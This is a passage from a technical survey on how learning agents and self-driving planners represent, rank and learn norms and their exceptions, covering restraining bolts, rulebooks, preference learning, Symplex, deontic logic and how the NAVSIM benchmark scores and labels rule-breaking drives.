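The agent then trains by ordinary trial and error with those penalties. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy with the right priorities always exists, and that any policy optimal under the calculated penalties has those priorities. This guarantee covers only optimal policies, so an agent that has not finished training may still break a higher-ranked norm to keep a lower-ranked one.

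Finding all the policies is slow because their number can grow exponentially with the number of states. But the agent learns a separate value for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm without finding the policies again.

When the merchant had only the prohibition on dangerous areas, and no higher-ranked duty to reach the market, it circled near its home until time ran out.

AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account of this work, explains why the researchers punish violations and do not reward compliance. Take the norm that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. Logically, a car satisfies this norm whenever there are no pedestrians. A car rewarded for compliance could therefore collect rewards on an empty road, and might learn to delay reaching its destination.

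The two systems also treat overridden norms differently. In Neufeld's earlier method, a driver who speeds to get a dying child to hospital gets no penalty, because the duty to speed overrides the speed limit. Neufeld thinks this is right when the driver did not cause the emergency. But it gives an agent no reason to avoid conflicts. A car that followed cyclists too closely would get no penalty for the swerves this made necessary. Restraining bolts would penalize the car for every such swerve, even a justified one, so it would have some reason to keep its distance.

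### Learned norms below written ones

In all these systems, people write both the norms and the ranking, whereas *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to learn some of the norms from recorded behaviour. It has two fixed tiers, with human-written safety and legal rules above the learned social norms. If the agent chooses an action that the upper tier forbids, the system replaces it with the closest permitted action.

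The agent can break the social norms, but doing so lowers its "reputation", a number w between 0 and 1. The system multiplies positive rewards by w and negative ones by 2 − w, so an agent with a reputation of zero gets no reward for success and twice the usual penalties. The reputation recovers gradually while the agent behaves well.

This makes the boundary between the tiers strict, but the agent can still trade social norms against its task. In a small grid, the shortest route to a goal broke a social norm by crossing a lawn. If the agent's reputation recovered in four steps, crossing the lawn was worth 86 and going around it was worth 67. If recovery took nine steps, crossing was worth −8.

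Varys and colleagues also trained a simulated car to get through a junction. In the recordings, this took between 217 and 225 time steps. A car with only the written rules took 150, accelerating abruptly to get through before it had to wait. A car with only the learned norms took about 160 and failed to stop for a vehicle with priority. A car with both tiers took about 225, and a statistical test found no difference between its driving and the recordings. However, the "human" recordings and most of the written safety rules came from the same standard model of driver behaviour.

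HAVA would not help with the fallen cyclist. The rules against crossing a solid line and against hitting people are both in the upper tier, which would leave the car with no permitted action. The designer would have to rank the rules within the tier.

### Driving rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy developed a way to rank as many rules as they needed. They define a rule as a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds the car spends above it. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between some of them. Outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x breaks less than y does.

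Priorities form a strict order when they rank every rule above or below every other. In one of their examples, which is close to the cyclist case, a car cannot stop before an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions has priority, so the car crosses the line.

Rulebooks can also leave some priorities unranked. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle and has time to stop. It can wait behind the obstacle, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room. The top rule is not to get stuck, so waiting is the worst option. If the rulebook doesn't rank keeping in lane against keeping clear of obstacles, it doesn't determine which of the other two is better. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because regulators can fix the priorities they care about and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car still has to choose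 an action, so developers add priorities until the order is complete.

Developers can refine a rulebook by adding a priority, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule below all the others. There is a proof that none of these changes reverses a preference the rulebook already had, but adding a rule higher up might.

In another of their examples, the outcome depends on how people divide up the rules. A car must either swerve into an oncoming vehicle and be at fault, or stay in its lane and hit an obstacle without being at fault. Their rulebook ranks at-fault collisions above other collisions, so the car stays. Because the order is strict, the car would also choose a severe collision that someone else caused over a minor one that was its own fault. Ranking collisions by who might get hurt would avoid this, and *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for self-driving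 software, lists separate rules for hitting vulnerable road users and hitting vehicles.

Chang and colleagues begin with a real case in which a Waymo car swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. To score a drive, they give each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it and add up the weights of the broken rules. With four rules in a single line, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule scores worse than breaking the other three together, which total 7. The sum reproduces the strict order only because it ignores how badly the car breaks each rule. It also ranks rules that the rulebook leaves unranked, because a rule with more rules below it gets a larger weight.

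A planner can use the priorities directly. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the planner first looks for a way to satisfy every rule. If there isn't one, it relaxes lower-priority rules step by step until it finds a solution.

People supply the order in all of these rulebooks. Censi and colleagues think national regulators should ideally set it after public debate. They suggest that a system learn details such as how much room local drivers leave around obstacles, and mention that it could learn some of the priorities too. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests using empirical studies or local data to complete the order for a particular place.

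### Inferring the order from people's choices

Few methods learn a strict order. A robot arm may have to keep a cup level while reaching for a shelf. A strict hierarchy limits the lower-priority task to movements that don't disturb the higher-priority one. According to *Learning Task Priorities from Demonstrations* (2017), methods that learned from demonstrations under such a hierarchy typically assumed the order. The paper's method lets people teach a robot priorities that can change during the movement.

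Hüyük and colleagues infer the order from choices between pairs of options. Their method, LORI, learns several reward functions, their ranking, and a threshold ε for each one. The probability that a person considers option x significantly better than option y on reward i is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ)))

where α controls how consistent people are. This probability is above one half only when the difference is larger than the threshold. The highest-ranked reward with a significant difference decides the choice. Earlier methods could learn the order in which people compare a given list of attributes, whereas LORI also learns what the attributes are.

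The first test of LORI used simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts' first priority was to keep patients' white blood cell counts above a safe level, and their second was to shrink the tumor. After learning from 1,000 comparisons of treatment histories, LORI correctly predicted 92.4% of new choices. A method that learned a single reward from the same comparisons predicted 89.1%, and inverse reinforcement learning from the treatment histories themselves predicted 88.1%. The simulated experts chose in exactly the way LORI assumes, which gave it an advantage.

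The other test used real decisions about liver transplants in the United States. The researchers counted each transplant as a preference for the recipient over everyone else on the waiting list. This gave them about 2.45 million comparisons from 3,942 organs and 4,070 patients. They described each patient by need (how long the patient would survive without a transplant) and benefit (how much longer the patient would live with one).

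LORI ranked need first, so if two patients' needs differed by more than about 65 days, no difference in benefit could reverse the choice. In the single-reward model, 1.6 days of extra benefit always made up for one day of need. LORI's ranking fits American practice, in which organs are offered to the sickest patients first and doctors may then decline an offer and wait for a better match.

The liver data record what people did, so a strict order can be learned from behaviour and not only from surveys. But each of those decisions required a choice between patients, and the records show who else was waiting. Ordinary driving rarely requires a choice between norms, and a recording of it doesn't show the options the driver rejected.

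Even good data cannot prove that an order is strict. If a strict order without thresholds explains a finite set of choices, a large enough weight on the top norm explains them equally well. A driver who crosses ten lines to lower the probability of hitting a cyclist by 0.001 shows that the weight on hitting a person is more than 10,000 times the weight on crossing a line. To conclude that the norm against hitting a person always comes first, a learner must assume that the order also holds for risks smaller than any in its recordings.

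## Learning exceptions to a rule

A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist may think the rule against crossing has an exception for emergencies, rather than ranking one norm above another. Lawyers and logicians call a norm defeasible if it holds by default but has exceptions. The rule still applies everywhere else, so the same driver waits behind a tractor instead of crossing the line to pass it.

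Writing all the exceptions into a rule fails because someone can always think of another. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) make this point in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* with a stock example from logic, the rule that birds fly. Penguins don't, and neither does a bird with an injured wing or one with its feet set in concrete. The rule against crossing solid lines has the same problem, since drivers may also have to cross one because of a fallen tree or a police officer waving them over.

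When norms are ranked by a fixed priority, the driver who swerves still breaks the lesser norm, but if that norm has an exception that covers the swerve, the driver breaks no norm. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) write exceptions as permissions, with a separate formula for when the agent is exempt from a norm.

### What a broken rule can mean

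When a learner sees someone break what looked like a rule, there are at least four possible explanations: the person made a mistake, the person knowingly did wrong, the rule has an exception, or there is no such rule.

Many learners have one of these explanations built in. Scobee and Sastry's method takes any violation as proof that there is no rule. Scheutz and Little's learner infers that both keeping and breaking the rule are permitted.

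*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes two learners that make opposite errors. Both know which plans can achieve a task, such as the possible routes between two towns. After watching a journey, the basic learner works out which plan the traveler followed and which other plans would have reached the same place. It lists whatever the traveler avoided as possibly forbidden, and permanently removes from that list anything the traveler did. For obligations, it starts with every possible one and deletes those that a journey fails to meet. One careless driver can therefore make the learner discard a rule that thousands of others obey.

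The second learner counts observations and keeps a rule if those for it outnumber those against it by more than a chosen ratio. With a ratio of 100, it keeps the rule against crossing the line even if one of 1,000 drivers swerves across it. But it treats the swerve as noise, so the rule still forbids swerving around a cyclist. The learner also could not record the exception, because the only condition it can attach to a norm is the task under way, as in "when traveling, do not pass through London".

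A learner can do better if it considers the exception as a separate hypothesis. The numbers in this table are made up.

| Hypothesis | Chance of crossing on a clear road | Chance of crossing with a person in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with no exceptions | 1% | 1% |
| Rule with an exception for people in the way | 1% | 90% |
| No rule | 30% | 90% |

Suppose the learner starts out thinking the three hypotheses are equally likely, then watches 20 drivers stay in lane on a clear road and one driver swerve around a cyclist. It now gives the rule with an exception a probability of 99%. It needs both kinds of demonstration to reach this conclusion, because the ordinary driving makes "no rule" very unlikely and the swerve makes a rule with no exceptions very unlikely.

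Equal starting probabilities favor the exception, because a rule could have countless exceptions. The same swerve also fits "except on Tuesdays" and "except in red cars". If the learner starts out thinking this exception is 100 times less likely than each of the other two hypotheses, one swerve raises its probability to 45% and a second raises it to 90%. So even with a low starting probability, a few conflict demonstrations are enough to learn the exception, as long as someone has included it among the candidates.

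The 1% in the table allows for mistakes, but wrongdoing is harder to deal with because it follows a pattern, as legitimate exceptions do. If impatient drivers regularly cross the line to pass tractors, the same calculation will produce an exception for tractors. Other people's reactions could separate the two cases. Oncoming drivers may sound their horns at someone overtaking a tractor but not at someone avoiding a cyclist. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, point out that punishment is evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to obey it, though their own experiments included no punishment. Oren and Meneguzzi note that a learner can't rely on such signals alone in a society where nearly everyone complies, because it will rarely see them.

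### A difficult duty mistaken for no duty

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested a learner that, like the one in the table, updates the probability of each candidate norm as it watches. In their simulated orchard, agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as the river beside it gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, one of which required the cleaner to clean the river whenever it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms.

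The newcomer learned most of the five norms in that time, but not the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. Averaged over 13 runs, its final confidence in this duty was only 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this is why the newcomer often concluded that the duty did not exist. They recommend that learners distinguish failing to keep a norm from not having one. The farmer's pursuit of the cleaner is itself a clue that the duty exists, since the farmer would otherwise have no reason to follow the cleaner with apples. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoided a similar error in their search for formulas by scoring the actions an agent chose instead of the states it reached.

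The newcomer also made the opposite error. It came to believe that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% polluted. No agent ever did so, because the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". By the end of the runs with five norms, the newcomer had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real.

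Some of the false norms were near-duplicates, such as the same rule with pollution thresholds of 30% and 40%. The newcomer accepted both because it assessed each norm as if it were the only one. This shortcut makes the calculation manageable, but it would make exceptions harder to learn. A rule and its exception explain the drivers' behaviour only together, so a learner that tests them one at a time may reject both.

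### Symplex and the pothole

Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, describe a learner that keeps a rule after experts have broken it. It combines two techniques. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Inductive logic programming searches for general rules, written in logic, that cover a set of examples. Symplex alternates between them:

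1. The deep Q-learner works out how to reach its goal, at first without any rules.
2. The program looks for an action that the deep Q-learner considers best but that no expert took in that state, and marks it as forbidden.
3. The logic component, called ACUITY, looks for a general rule that covers this action and the ones already forbidden.
4. The program adds a penalty to every action the rule covers, with larger penalties for newer rules. The deep Q-learner then trains again, and the cycle repeats.

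Deane and Ray tested Symplex in a traffic simulator. It learned that an action is invalid if it takes the car off the road or into a junction on a red light. People can read these rules, and because the rules refer to roads and lights instead of particular squares on a map, they also apply to streets the experts never drove on. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) had already combined logic programming with IRL to extract rules from people's movements. According to Deane and Ray, earlier methods of this kind learned only hard constraints.

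After Symplex had learned to stay on the road, Deane and Ray gave it new recordings from a larger grid, in which a pothole blocked the road. The experts broke the rule by leaving the road to go around the pothole, then came back. Symplex then learned a second rule that keeps the car from driving into the pothole.

If both rules are hard constraints, the car is stuck, because driving on breaks the new rule and going around breaks the old one. In Symplex, the car can leave the road but incurs a penalty for doing so. The penalty for entering the pothole is larger, so the car goes around. It keeps what it has already learned and does not have to train from scratch. The original restraining bolts could also handle exceptions, but they required retraining the agent after every change to the norms, which Neufeld and colleagues list as a weakness.

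A larger penalty for the newer rule does not always give the right result. Suppose the penalty is 10 for each step off the road and 20 for entering the pothole, and going around the pothole takes three steps off the road. The detour's total penalty is then 30, so the car drives into the pothole. The car follows the newer rule only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the total penalty for breaking the older one, which depends on the length of the detour.

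Strictly speaking, Symplex hasn't learned an exception here, because the rule "stay on the road" still covers the detour and the car incurs a penalty for breaking it. The same penalty applies where there is no pothole, so the car would also leave the road there if a short cut gained it enough. A true exception would remove the penalty only beside the pothole. ACUITY can produce a rule with such an exception, with help. When it first proposes "stay on the road", a person can reject the rule or supply an example that points towards a version with an exception for potholes.

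The Symplex paper illustrates the method with this one case and gives no success rates. *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) evaluates a generalized version called NSICRL. In simulated traffic, NSICRL learned hard constraints more efficiently and more accurately than existing methods. That result is little evidence of how well it learns exceptions, since hard constraints have none. For defeasible norms, the paper's main finding is that NSICRL can keep learning when new demonstrations contradict its earlier rules, which previous ICRL methods could not do.

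Deane later tested Symplex on Pac-Man in a doctoral thesis, *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction* (Deane, 2025). Symplex complied with the norms about as well as earlier systems with hand-written norms. It learned accurate rules sooner when a person corrected it, and a user study found the same benefit with real users.

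### Whether the latest rule should win

Symplex handles the pothole correctly because it learned the general rule first. If it had learned about potholes before learning to stay on the road, leaving the road would carry the larger penalty and the car would drive into the pothole. Similarly, a car that learned not to hit people before learning not to cross solid lines could hit the cyclist.

The order in which Symplex learns its rules depends on which recordings people supply first and which forbidden action the deep Q-learner assigns the highest value. Neither has much to do with how important a rule is. If a car learned a parking rule last, that rule would carry the largest penalty. Learning the weights from what experts do when rules conflict, as MESC-IRL does with its penalties, would be better justified.

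Recency is a more sensible guide when someone states the rules aloud. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) consider a person whose new instructions sometimes contradict earlier ones. They use a two-stage logic to work out what the person now wants.

The first stage derives what each instruction implies. A prohibition also applies to more specific actions, so "you cannot cook" implies "you cannot cook vegetables". An obligation also applies to more general actions, so "you must wear a helmet" implies "you must wear something on your head". In the second stage, a later instruction cancels any earlier implication that it contradicts.

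When two instructions conflict, their order determines whether the second creates an exception to the first or cancels it. Suppose your sister says "you cannot cook vegetables" and then "you must help cook vegetables". You should help, but the prohibition still applies to cooking peppers on your own. If she reverses the order, the prohibition cancels the obligation completely.

Olson and colleagues conclude that the popular principle of preferring the more specific rule is misleading. In many of the cases where it seems to work, the two rules don't conflict. For example, someone who must cook but must not cook vegetables can follow both rules by cooking something else.

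The logic that Olson and colleagues propose gives a questionable result for some driving instructions. If an instructor says "never cross a solid line" and later adds "cross it if someone falls in front of you", the logic correctly adds an exception. But if the instructor gives the emergency instruction first and the general rule later, the logic cancels the emergency instruction. Few learner drivers would understand the instructor that way. Under a legal maxim, a later general law does not repeal an earlier specific one. Olson and colleagues take every statement at face value and leave ambiguous or unreliable speakers to future work.

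Even where giving priority to the latest instruction works, the reasons for doing so do not apply to demonstrations. People who give instructions know what they have already said and can change it by saying something new. Drivers in a recording do not know which other recordings the learner has seen, so the learner cannot infer anything about what the drivers meant from the order of the recordings.

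### Using the purpose of a rule

Bench-Capon and Modgil propose that an agent should decide whether to break a rule by considering what the rule is for. In their example, bollards keep vehicles out of a park to protect the people in it. If someone has a heart attack in the park, the bollards endanger that person by keeping the ambulance out. Hard constraints on an agent can likewise block an action that would serve the rule's purpose.

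The main example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which serves safety and progress. A car comes up behind a stationary obstruction while another car approaches in the opposite lane, and both have time to stop. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 combinations of actions. The table shows the most important ones.

| The car | The oncoming car | What happens |
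|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows | Does anything | The car hits the obstruction and loses both progress and safety |
| Stops | Continues | The car loses progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows | The cars collide, and both lose progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Stops | The oncoming car loses progress |
| Mounts the pavement | Does anything | Pedestrians may be in danger |

When a car is coming the other way, changing lane is safe only if its driver stops, so most drivers would keep to the rule and wait. If nobody is coming, changing lane does no harm, whereas waiting delays the car and mounting the pavement could hurt someone. The agent can therefore work out both that it should break the rule and how. By the same reasoning, the car should swerve into the oncoming lane to avoid the fallen cyclist, because that lane is empty and there is a wall on the other side.

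But this reasoning also makes it easy to justify overtaking the tractor. The solid line may be there because drivers on that stretch often think the road is clear when it isn't. An agent that sees an empty lane and asks what the line is for may conclude that it can cross safely, which is the misjudgement the line may be there to prevent.

Bench-Capon and Modgil partly anticipate this. They follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that rules store the conclusions of earlier moral thinking so that people don't have to repeat it. Someone who meets a situation the rule doesn't fit should think it through and remember the answer as an exception. But the agent still has to recognize such situations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest relying on learned rules in familiar situations and adjusting them in new ones. The car would then stay behind the tractor, since slow vehicles are common, but reconsider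 the rule when a cyclist falls.

The agent also needs to know which values matter more. A driver who cares more about saving time than about safety could use the same table to justify forcing the oncoming car to stop. Bench-Capon and Modgil would take the ordering of values from court decisions and from stories with a clear moral, such as fables. They reject data mining because it accepts a norm according to how many cases support it, so it is good at finding rules but bad at finding exceptions. A single court decision can establish an exception for everyone.

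This criticism is fair of a learner that only counts how often drivers swerve, since it ignores one swerve among 1,000 drivers. It is less fair of a learner that compares drivers who had a person in the way with those who did not, since that learner needs only a few swerves to learn the exception. But a court's ruling also settles whether the driver was right to swerve, which a recording can't do.

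### Duties that begin with a violation

The duty to stop and help after knocking a cyclist down is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Such duties are hard to express in standard deontic logic, which defines an action as obligatory if people do it in every ideal world. No driver knocks anyone down in an ideal world, so "if a driver has knocked someone down, the driver stops" and "if a driver has knocked someone down, the driver leaves" are both vacuously true in every ideal world. The logic would therefore make both obligatory.

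Putting all the norms into one temporal logic formula causes a similar problem. The formula "the car is never over the line, and if it is over the line, it returns within three seconds" is false once the car has crossed, whatever the car does next, so an agent that only tries to make the formula true has no reason to return. Neufeld and colleagues instead write a separate formula for each kind of violation, with its own penalty. The car gets one penalty for crossing and another if it fails to return in time. After each penalty, the program resets the automaton for that norm to detect the next violation.

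Programs that learn norms from behaviour rather than from people often cannot represent a duty that arises from an earlier violation. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge this limitation in their own method, in which a norm can depend on the current task but not on an earlier violation. The rules that Symplex learned in traffic refer to the car's position and direction and the colour of the light. A duty to help an injured cyclist would need another term to record the collision. The obligations in the orchard experiment are better suited to such a duty because they have a trigger, a goal and a deadline. The trigger could be "has hit a cyclist" and the goal "has stopped to help", if someone includes these terms in the vocabulary.

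Even a learner with the right vocabulary would see few examples, because careful demonstrators rarely do anything they have to put right. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced older agents with newcomers who had to learn the norms by watching the others. The prohibition on eating too many apples persisted even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each applied to a single role and newcomers had few agents to learn it from. Newcomers would have even fewer chances to learn a duty that applies only after a violation.

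What people do after breaking a rule can also show whether the rule had an exception. In the earlier example, a carer promised to bring a patient's medicine at noon but went to help another patient who had fallen. A learner might infer that promises lapse in an emergency, in which case the carer owes the first patient nothing more. But if the carer comes back at half past twelve with the medicine and an apology, the promise was still in force, and the carer broke it for a good reason.

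## Large human datasets: driving records and example answers for language models

A few conflict demonstrations are enough to teach an exception, but in most experiments so far researchers had to stage them in small simulations. Large collections of human behaviour might already contain such demonstrations. Public driving datasets hold more than 100,000 recorded traffic scenes, and companies train language models on thousands of example answers.

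### How often recorded drivers break rules

NAVSIM is a benchmark for driving software, built from what its makers call the largest annotated public driving dataset. For each scene, the software gets camera images and proposes a path for the next four seconds. The recording shows what the human driver did in that time. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, ran the benchmark's checks on the human driver in all 103,288 training scenes.

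| Check | Scenes in which the driver scored zero | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 9.7% |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 2.1% |
| Driving direction | 876 | 0.8% |
| Time to collision | 18 | 0.02% |
| At-fault collisions | 10 | 0.01% |

The driver failed at least one check in 12.2% of scenes, but this figure includes carelessness and annotation errors as well as justified rule-breaking, and Guo and colleagues do not separate them. The lane-keeping check is also stricter than the law. It fails anyone who stays more than half a meter from the center of the route for two seconds outside a junction.

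The driving-direction check comes closest to the rule against crossing a solid line. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), a driver scores zero for covering at least six meters of oncoming lane within a second, and half marks for covering between two and six meters. Six meters a second is about 22 km/h, so a driver who goes around a parked van at walking pace passes. Guo and colleagues found 2,003 drivers who lost marks on this check. Of these, 876 scored zero, so the other 1,127 got half.

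If one in ten of the 876 was passing an obstruction, that would be nearly 90 demonstrations, although neighbouring scenes may show the same manoeuvre. Ten were enough in the earlier calculation with a regulariser, so a large dataset probably does supply enough examples of passing parked vans. But passing a parked van is a norm conflict only if some norm forbids waiting behind it, such as a duty not to block traffic. The counts don't show how many of these drivers, if any, were avoiding a person.

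The shares in the table probably overstate how often people break these rules in ordinary driving, because the benchmark leaves out many scenes of trivial driving, such as standing still or going straight at a steady speed. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains that most human driving is of this kind.

They also removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8 out of 1, mainly to get rid of annotation errors. This filter could also remove good demonstrations of norm conflicts, such as a driver mounting the pavement to let an ambulance through. Guo and colleagues found no scene in which the driver had left the drivable area. They could not attribute this to the filter, because the data still contained some scenes with collisions, which the filter should also have removed.

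Some rules are so widely broken that a violation reveals little about the driver's reasons. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how closely recorded drivers kept to speed limits and safe following distances, and found that they did not strictly follow either rule. A learner that assumed every speeding driver was resolving a norm conflict would infer far too many conflicts.

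### Scoring a planner when the human driver broke the rule

The second version of NAVSIM scores a planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the path. It multiplies together four penalty scores, for collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. It then multiplies the result by a weighted average of five other scores. In that average, time to collision and progress each have a weight of 5, and lane keeping and two measures of comfort each have a weight of 2.

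Suppose a parked van blocks the lane. A planner that passes it through the oncoming lane can score zero for driving direction, which makes its whole score zero. A planner that waits behind the van and makes no progress gets

(5 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.69

In the fallen cyclist case, hitting the cyclist and swerving into the oncoming lane can each multiply the score by zero, which leaves the two actions tied on the benchmark. Kasenberg and Scheutz used this same tie to define a norm conflict.

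Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a filter to avoid penalizing justified manoeuvres. Their example is a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get past a stationary obstacle. For each check, the planner's score m becomes

1 if the human driver scored 0 in the same scene, and m otherwise

If the human driver scored zero for passing the van in the oncoming lane, the planner can now do the same and score up to 1. If the human driver swerved around the cyclist and scored zero for direction, the planner can also swerve and score up to 1, but it still scores zero if it hits the cyclist.

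The filter depends only on what the driver did, not why. If the driver drifted into the oncoming lane while looking at a phone, the planner can drift too without penalty. The result is worse if the driver stayed in lane and hit the cyclist, because the filter then cancels the planner's penalty for the collision. Hitting the cyclist can then score up to 1, while swerving scores zero because the driver stayed on the correct side.

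The filter also applies only when the human driver scores exactly zero. A planner that exactly copies one of the 1,127 drivers with half marks for direction also gets half marks, which halves its total score. The benchmark therefore penalizes a planner for copying a driver who passes a van slowly but not for copying one who passes it fast.

Cao and colleagues themselves warned that the filter could hide important failures. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found one way this can happen. The benchmark runs the planner's path and the human's recorded path through the same simulation. On a fresh installation that followed the public instructions, numerical errors sent simulated cars off course. The human's path failed checks that the real driver had passed, so the filter gave the planner full marks on those checks.

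### Training a planner on the filtered scores

GTRS-Dense is a planner that rates 16,384 candidate paths and picks the highest-rated one. It learns partly by imitating the human's path and partly from labels showing which candidates pass each check. The program that writes the labels uses the same filter, so if the human driver failed a check, it marks every candidate in that scene as passing that check.

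This relabeling can change most of the labels for a check. In scenes where the human driver had failed lane keeping, a median of 14,391 candidates had also failed it. At their farthest, the relabeled candidates were a median of 6.1 meters from the center of the route, though the driver may have been only a little over half a meter from it.

In effect, the labels make an exception to the lane rule in each of these scenes. If the driver was avoiding a cyclist, the exception is about right, because the collision labels still rule out paths that hit the cyclist. If the driver was only drifting, the planner learns from the labels that any amount of drifting is acceptable in that scene.

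Guo and colleagues tested what the planner had learned by having it rank pairs of candidates, one that kept the lane rule and one that broke it. In test scenes where the human driver had kept to the lane, the planner ranked about 98% of pairs correctly in the median scene. In scenes where the driver had not, it ranked 71% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The two groups of scenes had similar numbers of failing candidates.

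They then trained the planner for 300 more steps, once with the published labels and once with the original labels restored, and repeated the comparison with three random seeds. The restored labels raised lane keeping by 2.5 to 3.5 points in test scenes where the driver had failed a check, and by 0.3 to 0.7 points elsewhere. The planner's successive plans became less consistent, and its overall score with the filter switched off did not clearly change.

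If the human driver in one of these scenes left the lane to get around an obstruction, a planner that keeps to the lane more closely may have learned the wrong behavior. We can't tell from the experiment without knowing why each driver left the lane. Marking the candidates as "unknown" would at least avoid teaching the planner that they all pass. Guo and colleagues tried leaving the affected labels out of training, and this also improved lane keeping overall.

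How the demonstrator behaves can matter more than the number of recordings. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zimmerlin and colleagues changed how a simulated expert brakes for pedestrians. The expert hit pedestrians at the same rate as before, but planners trained on its new demonstrations hit about a quarter as many as planners trained on the old ones.

### Constraints inferred from traffic recordings

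Instead of using written checks, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, infer constraints from traffic that drones filmed from above. Their method learns a cost φ for each move from one state to the next. The probability of the move is

p(next state | state) proportional to exp(−φ)

so moves that drivers often make should have a low cost. The planner then looks for a fast path on which φ never exceeds 0.05. People also supply limits by hand, including a top speed of 13.9 m/s and a distance of at least 10 meters from the vehicle in front. Geng and colleagues call φ a soft constraint, but the planner may never exceed the threshold, so it works like a hard one.

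The published training formula treats the term that makes the probabilities sum to one as a constant. If it were constant, the best fit would be a cost of zero for every move, much as a reward of zero fits any demonstration in IRL. A useful cost function needs that term to change with φ, so that making common moves more probable makes rare ones less probable.

Geng and colleagues trained the method on one of the datasets and tested it on recordings from three. They report that DRIVE violated the learned constraint 0% of the time and completed 86% of its drives successfully. The planner rejects moves with φ above 0.05, and the evaluation counts the same moves as violations. The 0% figure therefore shows that the planner stayed within the learned constraint, but not that the constraint matches the rules people follow.

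DRIVE would probably handle the fallen cyclist badly. If the recordings contain hardly any swerves, swerving carries a high penalty and the planner rejects it. The planner may also reject every path that stays in lane, because those come too close to the cyclist, which would leave it with no path.

### Asking people to compare drives

Researchers can show people videos of emergencies instead of waiting for drivers to meet them. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) created 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenarios. They showed pairs of drives through the same scenario to 65 annotators, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience, and asked which drive was more reasonable. The annotators gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs.

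The researchers scored every drive on 14 rules. The average drive broke four of them, and only about 4% of drives broke none. Both drives therefore broke rules in most comparisons, so trade-offs are far more common in this dataset than in recordings of ordinary traffic. More than 90% of the annotators agreed on 763 of the pairs, while the majority was 60% or less on 180.

Experts at the self-driving company Motional had ranked the 14 rules in a rulebook without seeing the annotators' answers. The ranking matched the annotators' overall preference in 78.9% of the pairs it could compare. It left 118 pairs undecided, so Helou and colleagues trained a small decision tree to settle those. The table compares the result with two models trained on the annotators' answers, using figures from Chang and colleagues' work on ScenicRules.

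| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Ranked rules plus decision tree | 78.4% |
| Weighted sum of violations (logistic regression) | 79.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |

The median annotator agreed with the overall preference 84.1% of the time, so none of the methods had much room to improve. The ranked rules and the weighted sum differed by less than the margin of error, so even a dataset full of trade-offs doesn't show whether people rank driving rules in a strict order or weigh them against each other.

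Chang and colleagues tested their own ranking on the same answers, and it agreed with people 80.9% of the time. Choosing a separate ranking for each scenario raised agreement to about 86%. Part of that gain is automatic, because the search picks whichever ranking best fits the answers for that scenario.

In one scenario that suggests what the extra ranking captures, several pedestrians walk close to the car. Under the standard ranking, the car should move away to keep a safe distance, but most annotators preferred it to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem and an abrupt manoeuvre would be harder for others to predict. A rule that counted only the distances the car had reduced might have led to the same choice without the extra ranking.

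The exact wording of a rule also matters. When Chang and colleagues counted a car as on the wrong side only if its center, rather than any part of it, was over the line, 69 of the ranking's choices changed and its agreement with people fell by two percentage points.

The videos are limited evidence about emergencies. They contain no cyclists or traffic lights, and the other road users never react to the car. Some videos don't clearly show whether the car hit anything. Annotators also have more time to think than a driver does.

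### A fallen scooter rider and a puddle

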